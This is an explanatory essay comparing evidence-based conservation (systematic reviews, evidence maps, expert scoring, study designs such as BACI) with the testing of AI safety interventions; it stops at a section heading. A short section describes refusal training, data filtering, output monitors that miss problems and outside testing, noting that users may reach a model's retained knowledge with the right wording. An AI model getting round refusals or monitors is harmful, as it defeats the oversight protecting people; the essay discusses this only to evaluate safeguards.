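# Evidence-based conservation as a model for testing which AI safety interventions work

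## What is evidence-based conservation, and why compare AI safety with it?

Evidence-based conservation uses tests of past interventions to decide how to protect species and habitats. Its practitioners search for those tests by a set method, judge how reliable each one is, and publish summaries for reserve managers and ministries. The movement took shape in the early 2000s, when a small group of ecologists set out to copy doctors' recent shift to evidence-based medicine. It now has its own journals, an organisation that oversees reviews, and a large public database, Conservation Evidence, at the University of Cambridge.

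AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers did not intend. Developers already use many safety techniques, often under time pressure, but there isn't much agreement about how well each one works. Conservationists were in a similar position twenty-five years ago.

### The complaint that started the movement

Pullin and Knight (2001), in *Effectiveness in conservation practice*, observed that conservationists mostly justified their proposed actions by experience, often acted without monitoring the effect, and rarely shared their results widely. The usual defence was that conservation is a crisis discipline, in which people have to act before good information arrives. Pullin and Knight replied that doctors face the same problem but had still moved from relying on personal experience to scientific evidence.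 They also argued that anyone who asks for scarce funds to carry out an action should be able to show good evidence for it.

Pullin then read 38 management plans for nature reserves, which six British organisations had written between 1996 and 2002. The resulting report, *Support for decision-making in conservation* (Pullin, 2003), was for English Nature, then the government's conservation agency for England. A management plan sets out what staff will do on a reserve and why. Of the plans, 71% used accounts of traditional land management as a justification, and 11% used primary scientific literature. More than half of the practical actions (58%) simply continued what people had traditionally done on the land. Two thirds of the plans showed no sign that the writer had considered an alternative. About half outlined some monitoring, but none considered the quality of the evidence behind an action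 or described a way of finding out whether the plan had worked.

Of 141 people who write these plans and replied to a questionnaire, only 23% usually or always used scientific papers, and 72% had never searched a library database electronically for a plan. Three quarters said that experience shaped their decisions more than measurement or experiment did. When Pullin interviewed 20 of them, 13 said that papers took too long to find. Pullin also asked a group of respondents who had reported that finding information was quick and easy why this was so. Nearly half said they looked only at what their own organisation had available.

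Pullin took these figures from plans for British reserves, chosen partly because they were available, and a written plan may leave out some of its author's reasoning. The figures also don't show that the managers were doing the wrong things. Traditional grazing may be exactly what a given meadow needs. Pullin did not try to judge that, but nobody who relied on these plans could have found out whether the grazing was right for the meadow.

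William Sutherland, a Cambridge zoologist, made the same complaint with Pullin, Knight and Paul Dolman in *The need for evidence-based conservation* (2004). They worried that much of conservation rested on myths. Paul Ferraro and Subhrendu Pattanayak made a different complaint in *Money for nothing?* (2006). They warned that even a manager with time to read everything would find little evidence about the effects of conservation projects, so funders might be paying for well-meant work that achieves nothing.

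The two complaints call for different remedies. Good summaries help a manager who has no time to read, but they cannot help much where nobody has run a decent test. Progress on the second problem has been slow. Tanya O'Garra, an Oxford researcher who looked back on the 2006 paper in a commentary for the environmental news site Mongabay in February 2026, reported that evaluations have multiplied, mostly as academic exercises, while the vast majority of conservation projects still go without one. Cost and technical difficulty explain part of this. O'Garra also blames incentives: admitting that a flagship project failed rarely earns anyone a promotion, and it may put the next grant at risk. (O'Garra chairs a working group that promotes such evaluations and was discussing funding for that work, so this is an advocate's account, though a well-informed one.)

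### What conservation took from medicine, and what it changed

The main thing conservation took from medicine was the systematic review, which answers one question using a method fixed in advance for searching, selecting, appraising and combining studies. Fixing the method guards against reviewers picking the studies they like, as they can in an ordinary review. According to the book chapter *Informing conservation decisions through evidence synthesis and communication*, systematic reviews began in the health sector with the Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that reviews medical treatments. The Collaboration for Environmental Evidence then applied them to conservation. Conservationists also wanted an institution to carry out reviews. Pullin had proposed an independent unit, like those that serve medicine, that would do this and send practitioners the results in a form they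 could use, and expected that governments and other funders would have to initiate it.

Much of the rest had to change. Doctors put great trust in randomised controlled trials, which assign treatment by chance so that the treated and untreated groups differ, on average, only in the treatment. Conservationists can seldom do this. Governments put parks where the land is remote or the politics allow, and randomised trials remain rare in the field, as Rhett Ayers Butler, the founder of Mongabay, noted in a 2026 survey of it. Reviewers would have had almost nothing to review if they had accepted only randomised trials, so they had to include weaker designs and find ways to grade them.

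Conservation also has more varied subject matter than medicine. Medicine deals with one species, as ialeUK's *What works in conservation?* points out, whereas conservation covers many species and habitats and pursues several aims at once. One team may judge a project by forest cover, another by the number of breeding birds and a third by changes in nearby household incomes, in which case their results do not give a single verdict.

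In *Defining and using evidence in conservation practice* (2019), Salafsky, Boshoven and colleagues, including Pullin and Sutherland, concluded that conservation could not adopt another field's framework "wholesale". They proposed defining evidence broadly, as any relevant information that someone uses to assess a hypothesis related to the question at hand. This can include informal field notes, controlled trials, syntheses of many studies and well-established principles.

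A definition this wide would be of little use if all evidence counted equally, so Salafsky and colleagues described a way to weigh sources, using the image of a pair of scales. Only sources relevant to the hypothesis go on the scales, and more reliable sources are heavier. Findings for the hypothesis go on one side and findings against it go on the other, with stronger findings placed farther from the pivot. The overall tilt shows the degree of support for the hypothesis. The method relies more on judgement than on a formula, and two careful people could reach different results.

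Salafsky and colleagues also separate generic claims from specific ones, using the example of an invented seabird colony at Eastern Bay. Published studies might support the generic claim that rats are a primary cause of nest predation on islands. The manager of Eastern Bay needs to know, more specifically, whether rats are the main problem on these islands, where cats may also be taking chicks. Before putting down poison, the manager would want to confirm that rats are present, that they cause at least some of the losses, and that poison is likely to remove them. Doctors also have to judge whether a generic claim holds in a specific case, but patients resemble one another more than islands do, so doctors can more often apply a published result directly.

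Even after these changes, the method suits some problems better than others. Researchers can readily test how one action affects one outcome when they study pest control or where to put nest boxes. A scheme that offers villagers other livelihoods, in the hope that they will clear less forest, has many more components, and its success depends heavily on local circumstances.

This history is the main reason to think medicine's methods might transfer again, from conservation to AI safety. Conservation had few trials, untidy subject matter and a habit of acting first, yet it adopted medicine's procedures for searching, appraising and summarising evidence after changing the standard of proof. ialeUK lists international development, crime reduction and education as other "messy" fields that increasingly use evidence in their decisions, in many countries through government "What Works" centres.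 Conservation's example shows that a field unlike medicine can adopt the method, but not that the field gets better results afterwards.

### The basic terms

An *intervention* is an action meant to change an outcome. Poisoning the rats on a seabird island is an intervention, and the outcome might be the number of chicks that survive to leave the nest.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the intervention. Nobody can observe it, so researchers estimate it, usually from a comparison group. Forest inside a national park may be standing because the law protects it, or because no road goes near it. *Measuring the effectiveness of protected area networks in reducing deforestation* (Andam and colleagues, 2008) took this into account in Costa Rica. As O'Garra recounts, it found that earlier research had overstated how much protected areas reduced deforestation by attributing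 the effect of their remoteness to protection.

Reviewers might use a *systematic review* to find out whether removing rats from islands helps seabirds breed. Before reading any results, they would write down which databases to search, which kinds of study to accept and how to grade the studies. That makes it much harder to drop a disappointing study later.

A *meta-analysis* is a statistical combination of the results of several studies into one estimate. In its simplest form it is a weighted average,

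combined effect = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …),

where each y is one study's result and each weight w is 1 divided by the variance of that result, so that precise studies count for more. Suppose one study of rat removal finds a gain of 0.4 chicks per nest with a variance of 0.01, and another finds a gain of 0.1 with a variance of 0.04. The weights are 100 and 25, and the combined estimate is (40 + 2.5) / 125, or 0.34 chicks per nest. This version assumes that the true effect is the same everywhere. Where islands differ, analysts use a version that lets the effect vary from place to place. Neither version can repair a badly designed study.

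An *evidence map* is a catalogue or grid showing which interventions have been tested for which outcomes, but not whether they worked. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie) keeps one on land use change and forestry that includes the Costa Rican study by Andam and colleagues. The entry lists the intervention (protected areas), the outcome (forest coverage), the country and the study design. The study combined matching, which pairs protected land with similar unprotected land, and difference-in-differences, which compares how much the two changed over time. The entry doesn't give the result, so readers have to open the study to find it. Maps are most useful for showing gaps, since an empty cell means that nobody has run the test yet or that the mapmakers didn't find it.

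A *synopsis* is a Conservation Evidence document that lists every known action for a species group, habitat or issue and summarises the tests of each. A manager with a rat problem can look up rat control in a synopsis on birds, read a short summary of each test, and see what else people have tried.

### Interventions in AI safety

Most of the AI systems discussed here are large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text, produce text in reply to requests, and can increasingly carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. People can intervene at several points as such a model is built and used.

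One common intervention is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. After the model's initial training on general text, the developer trains it further on requests such as how to make a nerve agent, and rewards it for declining. The developer hopes the model will then give fewer harmful answers. The underlying knowledge generally stays in the model, though, so a user who finds the right wording may still get at it. Too much of this training also makes the model refuse harmless questions from chemistry students.

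Developers can intervene earlier by filtering the training data. Before training the model, they remove certain documents, such as detailed material on dangerous pathogens. A model that was not trained on this material should have less to reveal, however cleverly someone asks. The filter may also remove useful biology, and it offers less protection if the model can look things up online.

A developer can also monitor outputs while people are using the model. A second program, often another AI model, reads what the first one writes or does and can block it or alert a person. A monitor can miss real problems and raise false alarms, and making it more sensitive usually means fewer misses but more false alarms.

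Outside testing before release is a less direct intervention. The developer gives access to a government institute or an independent company, whose testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. Their findings reduce risk only if somebody acts on them by repairing the model, delaying its release or withholding it. The counterfactual is what the developer would have released, and when, without outside testing.

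For refusal training and data filtering, it is in one respect easier than in conservation to find out what would have happened without the intervention. A developer with enough computing power can train two models that differ only in the data filter and ask both the same questions, while a conservation manager cannot observe the same island both with and without an intervention at the same time. But answers to test questions are only an indirect measure of harm in the world, which is the outcome people care about.

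The claim also has to be specific enough to test. Salafsky and colleagues contrast the hypothesis that seabirds are nesting successfully in Eastern Bay with a better one, which names the species and requires at least 100 breeding pairs to have raised an average of one chick or more in each of the last five seasons. "Filtering makes the model safer" is as vague as the first hypothesis. A better version would specify the documents removed, the questions put to the model, the largest share of correct answers that would still count as success, and whether that limit has to hold after someone deliberately retrains the model on the removed material.

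When claims take that form, we can ask whether each technique reduces risk, by how much, and who has checked. Who has checked matters because developers do most of the testing of their own techniques, and a company with a product to release has at least as much reason to hope for a good result as a conservation charity with a grant to renew.

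## How does conservation decide that an intervention works?

Conservationists have two main ways to judge an action from a set of studies. Teams following the standards of the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence carry out systematic reviews, each of which examines one question in depth. The Conservation Evidence team in Cambridge covers every action that anyone has tried or proposed within a whole subject, such as birds or peatland, but in less depth. A manager deciding whether to control foxes can consult both.

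### A systematic review, step by step

Reviewers begin by dividing their question into a population, an intervention, a comparator (what they compare the intervention with) and an outcome. Smith, Pullin and colleagues (2010), in *Effectiveness of predator removal for enhancing bird populations*, asked whether removing predators helps birds. The population is birds, the intervention is culling predators or moving them elsewhere, and the comparator would usually be a similar area where the predators remain. Smith and colleagues chose four outcomes: hatching success, fledging success (how many chicks survive to leave the nest), the number of breeding birds, and the number of birds after the breeding season. If they had asked only whether predator control "works", they could have picked whichever outcome looked best after seeing the results.

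The reviewers then write a protocol, which sets out how they will carry out each later step. Since November 2022, Environmental Evidence, the Collaboration's journal, has required authors to register the protocol in an open database, PROCEED, before they start the review. The Collaboration for Environmental Evidence (2023) also publishes a 16-question checklist for rating finished reviews as gold, green, amber or red on each question. A protocol is rated gold only if it was public before the review began and its authors had submitted it to an independent body for peer review. Reviewers may depart from the protocol if they explain why.

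Reviewers next search for studies, recording the exact terms they typed into each database so that others can repeat the search. They also look for "grey literature", meaning agency reports, theses and other documents that no commercial publisher controls. Researchers are less likely to write up and publish a test that showed no effect, so searching journals alone tends to make actions look more effective than they are. To check the search, reviewers draw up a separate list of relevant papers and see whether the search finds them. If it misses several, it is probably missing others too.

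A broad search returns thousands of papers, most of them irrelevant. Reviewers screen them against written criteria, usually on titles and abstracts first and then on the full text, and they give a reason for each paper they reject at the second stage. At least two people should screen independently, and they should report how well they agreed. Simple percentage agreement flatters them, because two people who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

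κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two reviewers each keep 10 of 100 abstracts, but have only 5 in common. They agree on 90 abstracts, the 5 that both kept and the 85 that both rejected. Chance alone would give agreement of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44, which is low enough that the reviewers should discuss what their criteria mean.

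Reviewers then appraise each study that remains. They judge its internal validity, which is how far its design and conduct support its own conclusion, and its external validity, which is how far the result would hold elsewhere. They use a form written in advance, which ideally two people fill in separately. They may exclude a study with no proper comparison, or keep a weak study but give it less weight. They also copy the numbers from each study into a table that readers can check.

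In the last step, synthesis, reviewers should calculate a combined estimate by meta-analysis only when an average across the studies would be meaningful. If the studies differ too much, reviewers should describe the results in a structured written account and explain why they did not pool the numbers. The Collaboration's checklist rules out "vote-counting", in which reviewers tally the studies for and against. Suppose ten teams each fence a handful of nests, and fencing saves a few extra chicks. Most teams will report no statistically significant effect because they have so few nests, and a tally would suggest that fencing fails. A meta-analysis of the same studies might well detect the gain.

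Smith and colleagues pooled 83 studies from six continents. According to the Conservation Evidence database's summary, they found that removing predators tended to increase hatching and fledging success and the number of breeding birds. The number of birds after the breeding season also tended to rise on mainlands, but not on islands. Whether the predators were native made no difference. Reviewers look for differences like the one between mainlands and islands because a single average can hide them.

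An earlier meta-analysis of 20 studies had a different result for one of these outcomes. It found large gains in hatching success and more birds in autumn, but no significant effect on the number that bred, according to the database entry *Remove or control predators to enhance bird populations and communities* (Williams, Child and colleagues, 2020). The difference is serious for a threatened species, because extra birds in autumn do little good if they die before spring. The later review had four times as many studies, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

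### What a map of the evidence can and cannot tell

The Collaboration for Environmental Evidence also has a standard for evidence maps, which it calls systematic maps. According to its *Aims and Scope*, reviewers start a map as they would a review, with a protocol, a systematic search and systematic screening, but stop before combining the results.

*What is the evidence that counter-wildlife crime interventions are effective* (Rytwinski, Muir and colleagues, 2024) maps research on patrols, arrests, customs inspections and similar measures to protect wildlife in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The team included staff from the US Fish and Wildlife Service, which funds such work and wanted to know what evidence supported its grants.

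After removing duplicates, they had 36,430 records from their database searches. They had planned to read every title and abstract, but used a machine-learning program to put the papers most likely to be relevant first. They stopped after about 25,000 records because the last 6,500 had contained nothing relevant, which left 11,385 unread. They reported this departure from their protocol. The unread records may include a few relevant papers, but finding none in the last 6,500 suggests there are not many.

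They ended up with 530 studies. None had assigned a measure to places or groups at random. Only 59, or 11%, compared the measure with its absence, either in the same place beforehand or in another place without it. In most studies, the researchers had collected data only after the measure was in force. If poaching fell, they could not tell whether patrols had reduced it or something else had, such as a drop in the price of ivory.

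Another problem was that researchers measured a biological outcome, such as the number of animals, in only 11% of cases. They mostly used surrogate measures, which stand in for the outcome that matters, such as the number of snares found, the number of arrests or the weight of contraband seized. These can be hard to interpret. For example, customs officers may seize more ivory because they have become better at finding it or because smugglers are moving more. In two thirds of cases, the intervention also took place alongside other conservation action, such as managing a protected area or offering villagers new sources of income.

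Rytwinski and colleagues arranged the studies in grids, with the measures as rows and the outcomes as columns. The grids showed many studies of patrols and animal numbers, but few on plants or on Latin America, and none on rehabilitating offenders. As in any evidence map, a large number of studies on patrols does not mean that patrols work, and the team did not formally appraise the studies. The most useful finding for a funder may be that few of the studies had a comparison, because more studies without one would do little to show whether the measures work.

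### How Conservation Evidence builds its database

A review or map starts from a chosen question. The Conservation Evidence team instead tries to cover everything a manager might do, including actions nobody has tested. *Building a tool to overcome barriers in research-implementation spaces* (Sutherland, Taylor and colleagues) gives the fullest account of the team's method.

The team picks a subject, such as bats or amphibians, and recruits an advisory board of researchers, practitioners and policy-makers, with about a dozen members on average. Together they list every action that people have tried or suggested for that subject and could realistically carry out. They keep the actions narrow, so setting fishing lines from the side of the boat to avoid catching seabirds and setting the lines underwater are separate entries. Since 2018 the board has also reviewed each synopsis's protocol, which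 the team publishes in advance.

To find the studies, the team mostly goes through journals issue by issue, usually starting from volume one. Staff read the title and abstract of every paper and file anything relevant by subject. By 2021 they were regularly searching 30 general conservation journals and had searched 330 specialist ones, along with more than 300 journals in other languages. Reading this way is slow at first, but unlike with a database search, staff can find actions nobody had thought to search for, and they need to read each issue only once. Someone reading a mammal journal for the bat synopsis also files the papers on deer for whoever writes about deer later. The method works poorly for very large journals such as *PLoS ONE*, and for some narrow subjects the team uses search terms instead.

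A study is included only if someone carried out the action and someone measured its effect in numbers. This excludes computer models that predict what an action would do, as well as studies that compare where species live in areas with different long-standing management. *What Works in Conservation*, the team's annual book, explains that such studies can suggest an action might help but don't provide direct evidence that it caused an effect.

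The team then summarises each study in a paragraph of about 150 to 200 words, in plain English and always in the same order. One entry, Conservation Evidence's *Control mammalian predators on islands for seabirds*, includes a test on Marion Island in the Southern Ocean. After 14 years of cat control, the breeding success of great-winged petrels had risen from 0–21% to 56–60%. The summary gives the number of nests and identifies the test as a before-and-after study, so readers can see that other changes on the island could have contributed to the rise. It also reports that observers found no sign of cats killing petrels by 1990, which makes cat control a likely explanation for the rise.

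That sort of judgement is largely up to the reader, because the team does not formally appraise studies as systematic reviewers do. It reports each study's design, points out major concerns, and leaves out a study only in exceptional cases, such as when the comparison is plainly invalid. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that the short "key messages" at the top of each entry may tempt people to count the studies for and against. They have added a warning to the website, but a busy manager may well count them anyway.

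### How experts score the evidence

A panel of experts then reads the summaries and gives each action three scores from 0 to 100%. The experts should rely only on the evidence in the synopsis.

*Effectiveness* depends on the direction and size of the effects in the studies but not on the number or quality of the studies, so one poor study with a large effect can produce a high score. *Certainty* is how confident the experts are that the effectiveness score applies wherever people might use the action. It depends on the number and quality of the studies and on the range of species and places they cover. *Harms* are bad effects on the group of species or habitat that the synopsis is about, so if a poison protects seabirds but kills lizards, the lizard deaths would not affect the harms score in the bird synopsis.

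An action can get a low certainty score because the studies are weak, or because they are strong but all come from one place. A manager might want to keep these two reasons apart. For example, the amphibian synopsis had four studies on leaving dead trees standing in forests, all from the United States and three of them from Virginia. A forester in Virginia could reasonably trust them more than a panel considering amphibians everywhere could.

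The experts score by the Delphi method. Each expert first scores alone, then sees the other members' anonymous scores and comments, and may revise. This repeats for two or three rounds, and the team takes the median of the final scores. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful member to sway the others. In most synopses, the experts also see the category that follows from their scores, and if enough of them object strongly, the panel scores the action again.

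One clear advantage of panel scoring over meta-analysis is that experts can combine results in different units. When people rewet a drained bog, one study may report the return of *Sphagnum* moss and another a fall in tree cover. An average of the two would be hard to interpret, but an expert can recognize both as good signs and conclude that rewetting works. Where the studies do report comparable numbers, the team itself considers a meta-analysis more robust and points out actions that would merit one.

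The median scores determine the category, using fixed thresholds:

| Category | Effectiveness | Certainty | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | Over 60% | Over 60% | Under 20% |
| Likely to be beneficial, *either* | Over 60% | 40–60% | Under 20% |
| *or* | 40–60% | 40% or more | Under 20% |
| Trade-off between benefit and harms | 40% or more | 40% or more | 20% or more |
| Unknown effectiveness (limited evidence) | Any | Under 40% | Any |
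| Unlikely to be beneficial | Under 40% | 40–60% | Under 20% |
| Likely to be ineffective or harmful, *either* | Under 40% | Over 60% | Any |
| *or* | Under 40% | 40% or more | 20% or more |

### The thresholds at work

*The effect of scientific evidence on conservation practitioners' management decisions* (Walsh, Dicks and Sutherland, 2014) gives scores for 28 ways of protecting birds from predators, collected for a survey of managers. Ten experts with long experience of bird predation scored the actions in three rounds and gave reasons for their scores. The paper doesn't include scores for harms, so the categories below assume that harms are low. The last column shows how much depends on that assumption.

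| Action | Effectiveness | Certainty | Category if harms are under 20% | Category if harms are 20% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control mammalian predators on islands | 80.5 | 77.5 | Beneficial | Trade-off between benefit and harms |
| Put electric fencing around nesting areas | 60 | 59 | Likely to be beneficial | Trade-off between benefit and harms |
| Use aversive conditioning on nest predators | 9 | 60 | Unlikely to be beneficial | Likely to be ineffective or harmful |
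| Use mirrors to deter nest predators | No score | 0 | Unknown effectiveness | Unknown effectiveness |

Controlling mammals on islands easily clears both thresholds. The assumption about harms matters because poison meant for rats can kill the birds it is supposed to protect. Three of the other actions in the table, including coloured baits and bait dispensers, are meant to prevent this. Conservation Evidence has also assigned categories to some bird actions without a harms score. It labels *Control avian predators on islands* "likely to be beneficial", the category that the scores of 50 and 45 in the table would give, and records the harms as "not assessed".

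Electric fencing would have reached the top category, "beneficial", if each score had been two points higher, and nobody should think that ten experts can judge fences that precisely. Sutherland and colleagues also worry about false precision and have considered replacing the percentages with broad groups. The categories are a convenience, so a manager choosing between two actions on either side of a cut-off should look at the studies.

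Aversive conditioning means teaching predators to leave nests alone, for instance by putting out eggs containing something that makes them sick. Researchers have tested it, and the panel concluded with moderate certainty that it does little to stop predators taking eggs and chicks. Walsh and colleagues found no tests of mirrors, so they did not ask the panel to assess them and recorded a certainty of zero. That zero means there is no evidence for or against mirrors, whereas there is evidence that aversive conditioning has little or no benefit.

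People often confuse these two situations. Managers may abandon a useful but untested intervention because they read "no evidence" as "doesn't work", or keep paying for a useless one because they read it as "not yet disproved". The money for aversive conditioning is probably better spent elsewhere. If mirrors are cheap and somebody is keen to try them, the right response is to put them up at some nests but not others and count the chicks.

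For some interventions, a few tests exist but don't establish whether they work. Naphthalene, the chemical in old-fashioned mothballs, scored 0 for effectiveness at keeping mammals away from nests, but its certainty score was only 10, so it belongs under "unknown effectiveness" along with the mirrors.

Under these thresholds, again assuming low harms, two of the 28 actions are "beneficial" and five are "likely to be beneficial". One, aversive conditioning, is "unlikely to be beneficial". The other 20 are of unknown effectiveness, five because they have no tests and 15 because their tests give too little certainty. One of the 20 is keeping pet cats indoors at night, for which the team found no test of the effect on birds.

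Only one action out of 28 received a reasonably confident negative verdict. Across the 23 actions the panel scored, those with higher effectiveness scores also tended to have higher certainty scores (a rank correlation of 0.83). Perhaps researchers keep studying what seems to work and drop what doesn't, or failed tests go unpublished. Experts may also find it hard to feel certain about a weak effect. Whatever the reason, the scores are better for identifying promising actions than for ruling out bad ones.

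Conservation Evidence (2026) reported in its spring update that its database covered 4,120 actions, up from about 1,800 in 2018, and summarised 9,550 studies. That is a little over two studies per action, although one study can count towards several actions, and the studies are spread very unevenly. The team has also used software to screen about 250 million papers for ones that may be relevant, and is developing language models to extract the key facts from them.

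### Cost, speed and rigour

The average systematic review took one person about 164 working days, and the average map took 211, according to an analysis reported by the Stockholm Environment Institute. The analysis combined data on 66 reviews and 20 maps that the Collaboration published between 2012 and 2017 with a survey of 33 experienced reviewers about how fast they work. Maps probably took longer because they usually cover a broader subject and many more papers, although some advocates describe them as quick and cheap. A researcher at the institute knew of one project that took about six weeks and another that took about five years.

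Reviewing each of the 4,120 actions in the Conservation Evidence database separately, at 164 days per review, would take one person roughly 3,000 years. The true figure would be lower, since many of the actions have few studies or none. The main argument for the Cambridge method is that it saves much of this time by sharing one search among hundreds of actions. A small team can cover a whole subject in one to three years, and the summaries are ready before anyone needs them.

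Conservation Evidence is less rigorous than a full systematic review. It may miss studies in places it hasn't searched, it doesn't formally appraise each study, and it usually gives no pooled estimate of the effect. Sutherland and colleagues accept this, and recommend a full systematic review where there are many studies, their results conflict, the subject is contentious, or a wrong answer would do serious damage. Killing predators meets most of those conditions, so it makes sense that the database entry on predator control rests on a systematic review and a meta-analysis.

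Sometimes a decision can't wait for a systematic review, for example when an invasive species is spreading or a minister wants advice within weeks. People then turn to *rapid evidence assessment*, a shortened review. The term has been used loosely, so 39 specialists met in workshops to define it. *A Standardized Definition of Rapid Evidence Assessment for Environmental Applications* (Webb, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) describes a structured process in which reviewers are as rigorous as time and money allow and report what they gave up. The steps are much the same as in a systematic review, but reviewers can do each one less thoroughly if they explain how and why. The assessment should take weeks or months.

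Webb and colleagues suggest choosing a method by weighing the harm from a wrong answer against the harm from a late one. An informal look at the literature is enough if a mistake would do little harm and a delay would do a lot. A systematic review is worth the wait if a mistake would be serious and the decision can be put off. Rapid assessment is for cases in between, where the reviewers have modest resources and may need to use unpublished material.

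Rapid reviews often skip the steps that protect against bias. Harper, Rytwinski and Cooke (2023), in *Patterns and Pitfalls of Short-cuts Used in Environmental Management Rapid Reviews*, examined 26 rapid reviews on environmental subjects. Only four had a protocol written in advance, and many did not appraise the studies. Nearly half did not describe their methods in detail, so readers could not tell which steps the reviewers had left out. When medical researchers compared some rapid reviews with full ones, they found that the short-cuts hardly mattered in some cases but changed the size of the effect, or even its direction, in others. Webb and colleagues reply that a well-documented rapid assessment can still be more reliable than a badly done systematic review, and that many environmental decisions are currently made without either.

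## How misleading can a badly designed test be?

Reviewers and expert panels can only use the tests that people have run, and many of those tests cannot separate an action's effect from other changes happening at the same time. The weakness is usually the design, meaning when and where the researchers collected their data and whether they chose at random which places received the action. A poor design can make a useful action look harmful or a useless one look valuable.

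### The six designs

Christie, Abecasis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and addressing the prevalence and bias of study designs*, sorted tests of interventions into six designs based on whether the researchers had measured the outcome before the intervention, included an untreated group (the "control"), and assigned sites to the two groups at random.

| Design | Measured before? | Untreated group? | Random assignment? | Main way to go wrong |
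|---|---|---|---|---|
| After-only | No | No | No | There is nothing to compare the result with |
| Before-after | Yes | No | No | Something else changed at the same time |
| Control-impact | No | Yes | No | The groups already differed |
| Before-after-control-impact (BACI) | Yes | Yes | No | The groups were already changing at different rates |
| Randomised control-impact | No | Yes | Yes | Chance differences between the groups |
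| Randomised BACI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Chance differences, though the earlier data help to correct them |

Conservation Evidence's *Terms used for study designs* gives a simple example of an after-only study, in which researchers measure how much birds use nest boxes at one site. Full boxes would show that birds will use them, but the same birds might otherwise have nested in tree holes.

In a before-after design, researchers compare the same place before and after an action, so they credit the action with anything else that changed in between. An AI developer would make the same mistake by adding a safety filter to a new model and comparing it with last year's model. In a control-impact design, researchers compare treated and untreated places at the same time, so changes in the weather matter less. But managers seldom choose sites at random. They may treat the best meadow or the one nearest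 the office, which would have differed from the others even without treatment.

Doctors call the randomised control-impact design a randomised controlled trial. Random assignment can still put the better sites in one group, especially when there are only a few sites, but it isn't biased towards either group. After-only and before-after studies can't be randomised in this way because they have no second group.

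### One set of counts, three answers

Suppose a manager raises the water level on some wet meadows to help lapwings, which are wading birds. The treated meadows had an average of 20 lapwings each beforehand and 18 afterwards. Over the same period, the average on untreated meadows nearby fell from 12 to 8. An after-only study would report 18 birds and give no estimate of the effect. The other designs give three different estimates:

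- before-after: 18 − 20 = −2
- control-impact: 18 − 8 = +10
- BACI: (18 − 20) − (8 − 12) = +2

The before-after figure suggests that the water drove lapwings away, but numbers also fell on the untreated meadows, perhaps because of a cold spring. The control-impact figure suggests a large success, but the treated meadows had 8 more birds to begin with. The BACI calculation allows for both problems by subtracting the change on the untreated meadows from the change on the treated ones.

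The answer of +2 depends on an assumption, called parallel trends, that without the extra water the treated meadows would have changed by the same amount as the untreated ones. They would have lost 4 birds and ended with 16, so the 18 birds actually there are 2 more than expected. Nobody can observe that outcome, because the treated meadows did get the water. If they lay in a sheltered valley and would have lost only 2 birds without it, the water had no effect.

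The assumption also depends on whether we measure change in numbers or proportions. The untreated meadows lost 4 birds, which was a third of their total. If the treated meadows would also have lost a third without treatment, they would have ended with about 13.3 birds, and the effect is +4.7. Both calculations are reasonable, and a careful researcher would choose between them before seeing the results. Counts from several earlier years would help show whether the two groups had risen and fallen together, and whether by similar numbers or similar proportions. Even then, the groups might have diverged later for some other reason.

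A BACI study can also go wrong if the action affects the untreated sites. If some lapwings moved from the dry meadows to the wet ones, each bird that moved would count twice, once as a loss on the untreated land and once as a gain on the treated land. The manager could then report a success even though the total number of lapwings had not increased.

### Why more sites don't help

Christie and colleagues divide the error in an estimate into three parts:

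estimate − true effect = design bias + modelling bias + statistical noise.

Design bias comes from how the researchers collected the data. Modelling bias comes from analysing the data with an unsuitable statistical model. Statistical noise is chance variation that depends on which meadows the researchers happened to count and on which days. A larger sample reduces the noise, and a better analysis can reduce the modelling bias, but to remove design bias, researchers generally have to collect different data.

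Suppose the true effect on the lapwings is +2. The before-after estimate is then wrong by −4, the decline that would have happened anyway, and the control-impact estimate is wrong by +8, the gap between the groups at the start. Counting more meadows of the same kinds would measure the decline and the gap more precisely but would not remove either from the estimates.

More data can make matters worse for someone who relies on the margin of error. Suppose the before-after estimate of −2 comes from ten meadows and has a standard error of 3. The 95% confidence interval, the usual range of uncertainty around an estimate, runs from about −8 to +4 and includes the true value. With 1,000 meadows, the standard error falls to 0.3, because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The interval now runs from about −2.6 to −1.4, so the researcher would be wrongly confident that raising the water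 harms lapwings.

Christie, Amano and colleagues had measured this problem in a simulation a year before the six-design comparison, in *Simple study designs in ecology produce inaccurate estimates of biodiversity responses*. They invented an animal population and an event that changed its density. To make the simulation realistic, they used 47 real ecological datasets to set the size of background changes and starting differences between sites. They then estimated the event's effect with five study designs and various numbers of sites.

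| Design | Got the direction right | Got the direction right and came within 30% of the true size | Change in that last figure when sites per group rose from 2 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACI | At least 94% | At least 66% | +26.7 points |
| Randomised control-impact | At least 91% | At least 51% | +3.8 points |
| Before-after | About 76% | At least 22% | +0.2 points |
| Control-impact | About 75% | At least 20% | +0.3 points |
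| After-only | About 50% | At least 9% | −0.4 points |

The after-only design, which compared the first and last counts made after the event, was no better than a coin toss at telling whether the effect was good or bad. Before-after and control-impact studies gave the wrong direction for the effect about a quarter of the time. Using 25 times as many sites made almost no difference.

I would not read much into BACI's lead over randomised trials here.

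Christie and colleagues defined the true effect as the change at affected sites minus the change at unaffected ones, which is what a BACI calculation estimates. Parallel trends therefore held by definition, but they may not hold in the field. Random assignment guards against differences between groups in both trends and starting points.

BACI also has a drawback that matters in small studies. It combines four averages instead of two, and each adds noise. With two sites per group, about 45% of the simulated BACI studies had a confidence interval that included zero, so the researcher could not have told whether there was an effect. Only about 1% gave a statistically significant result in the wrong direction.

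This is a problem for meta-analysis, which usually weights studies by precision alone. A before-after study of 1,000 meadows would count for far more than a BACI study of 20. Christie and colleagues proposed weights based on both design and sample size, and applied them to 96 pooled results from three published meta-analyses. The conclusion stayed the same for 74 results, while 19 lost statistical significance and 3 gained it. None changed direction. These weights reduce the influence of weak studies but cannot correct an error that all the studies share.

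### How common the weak designs are

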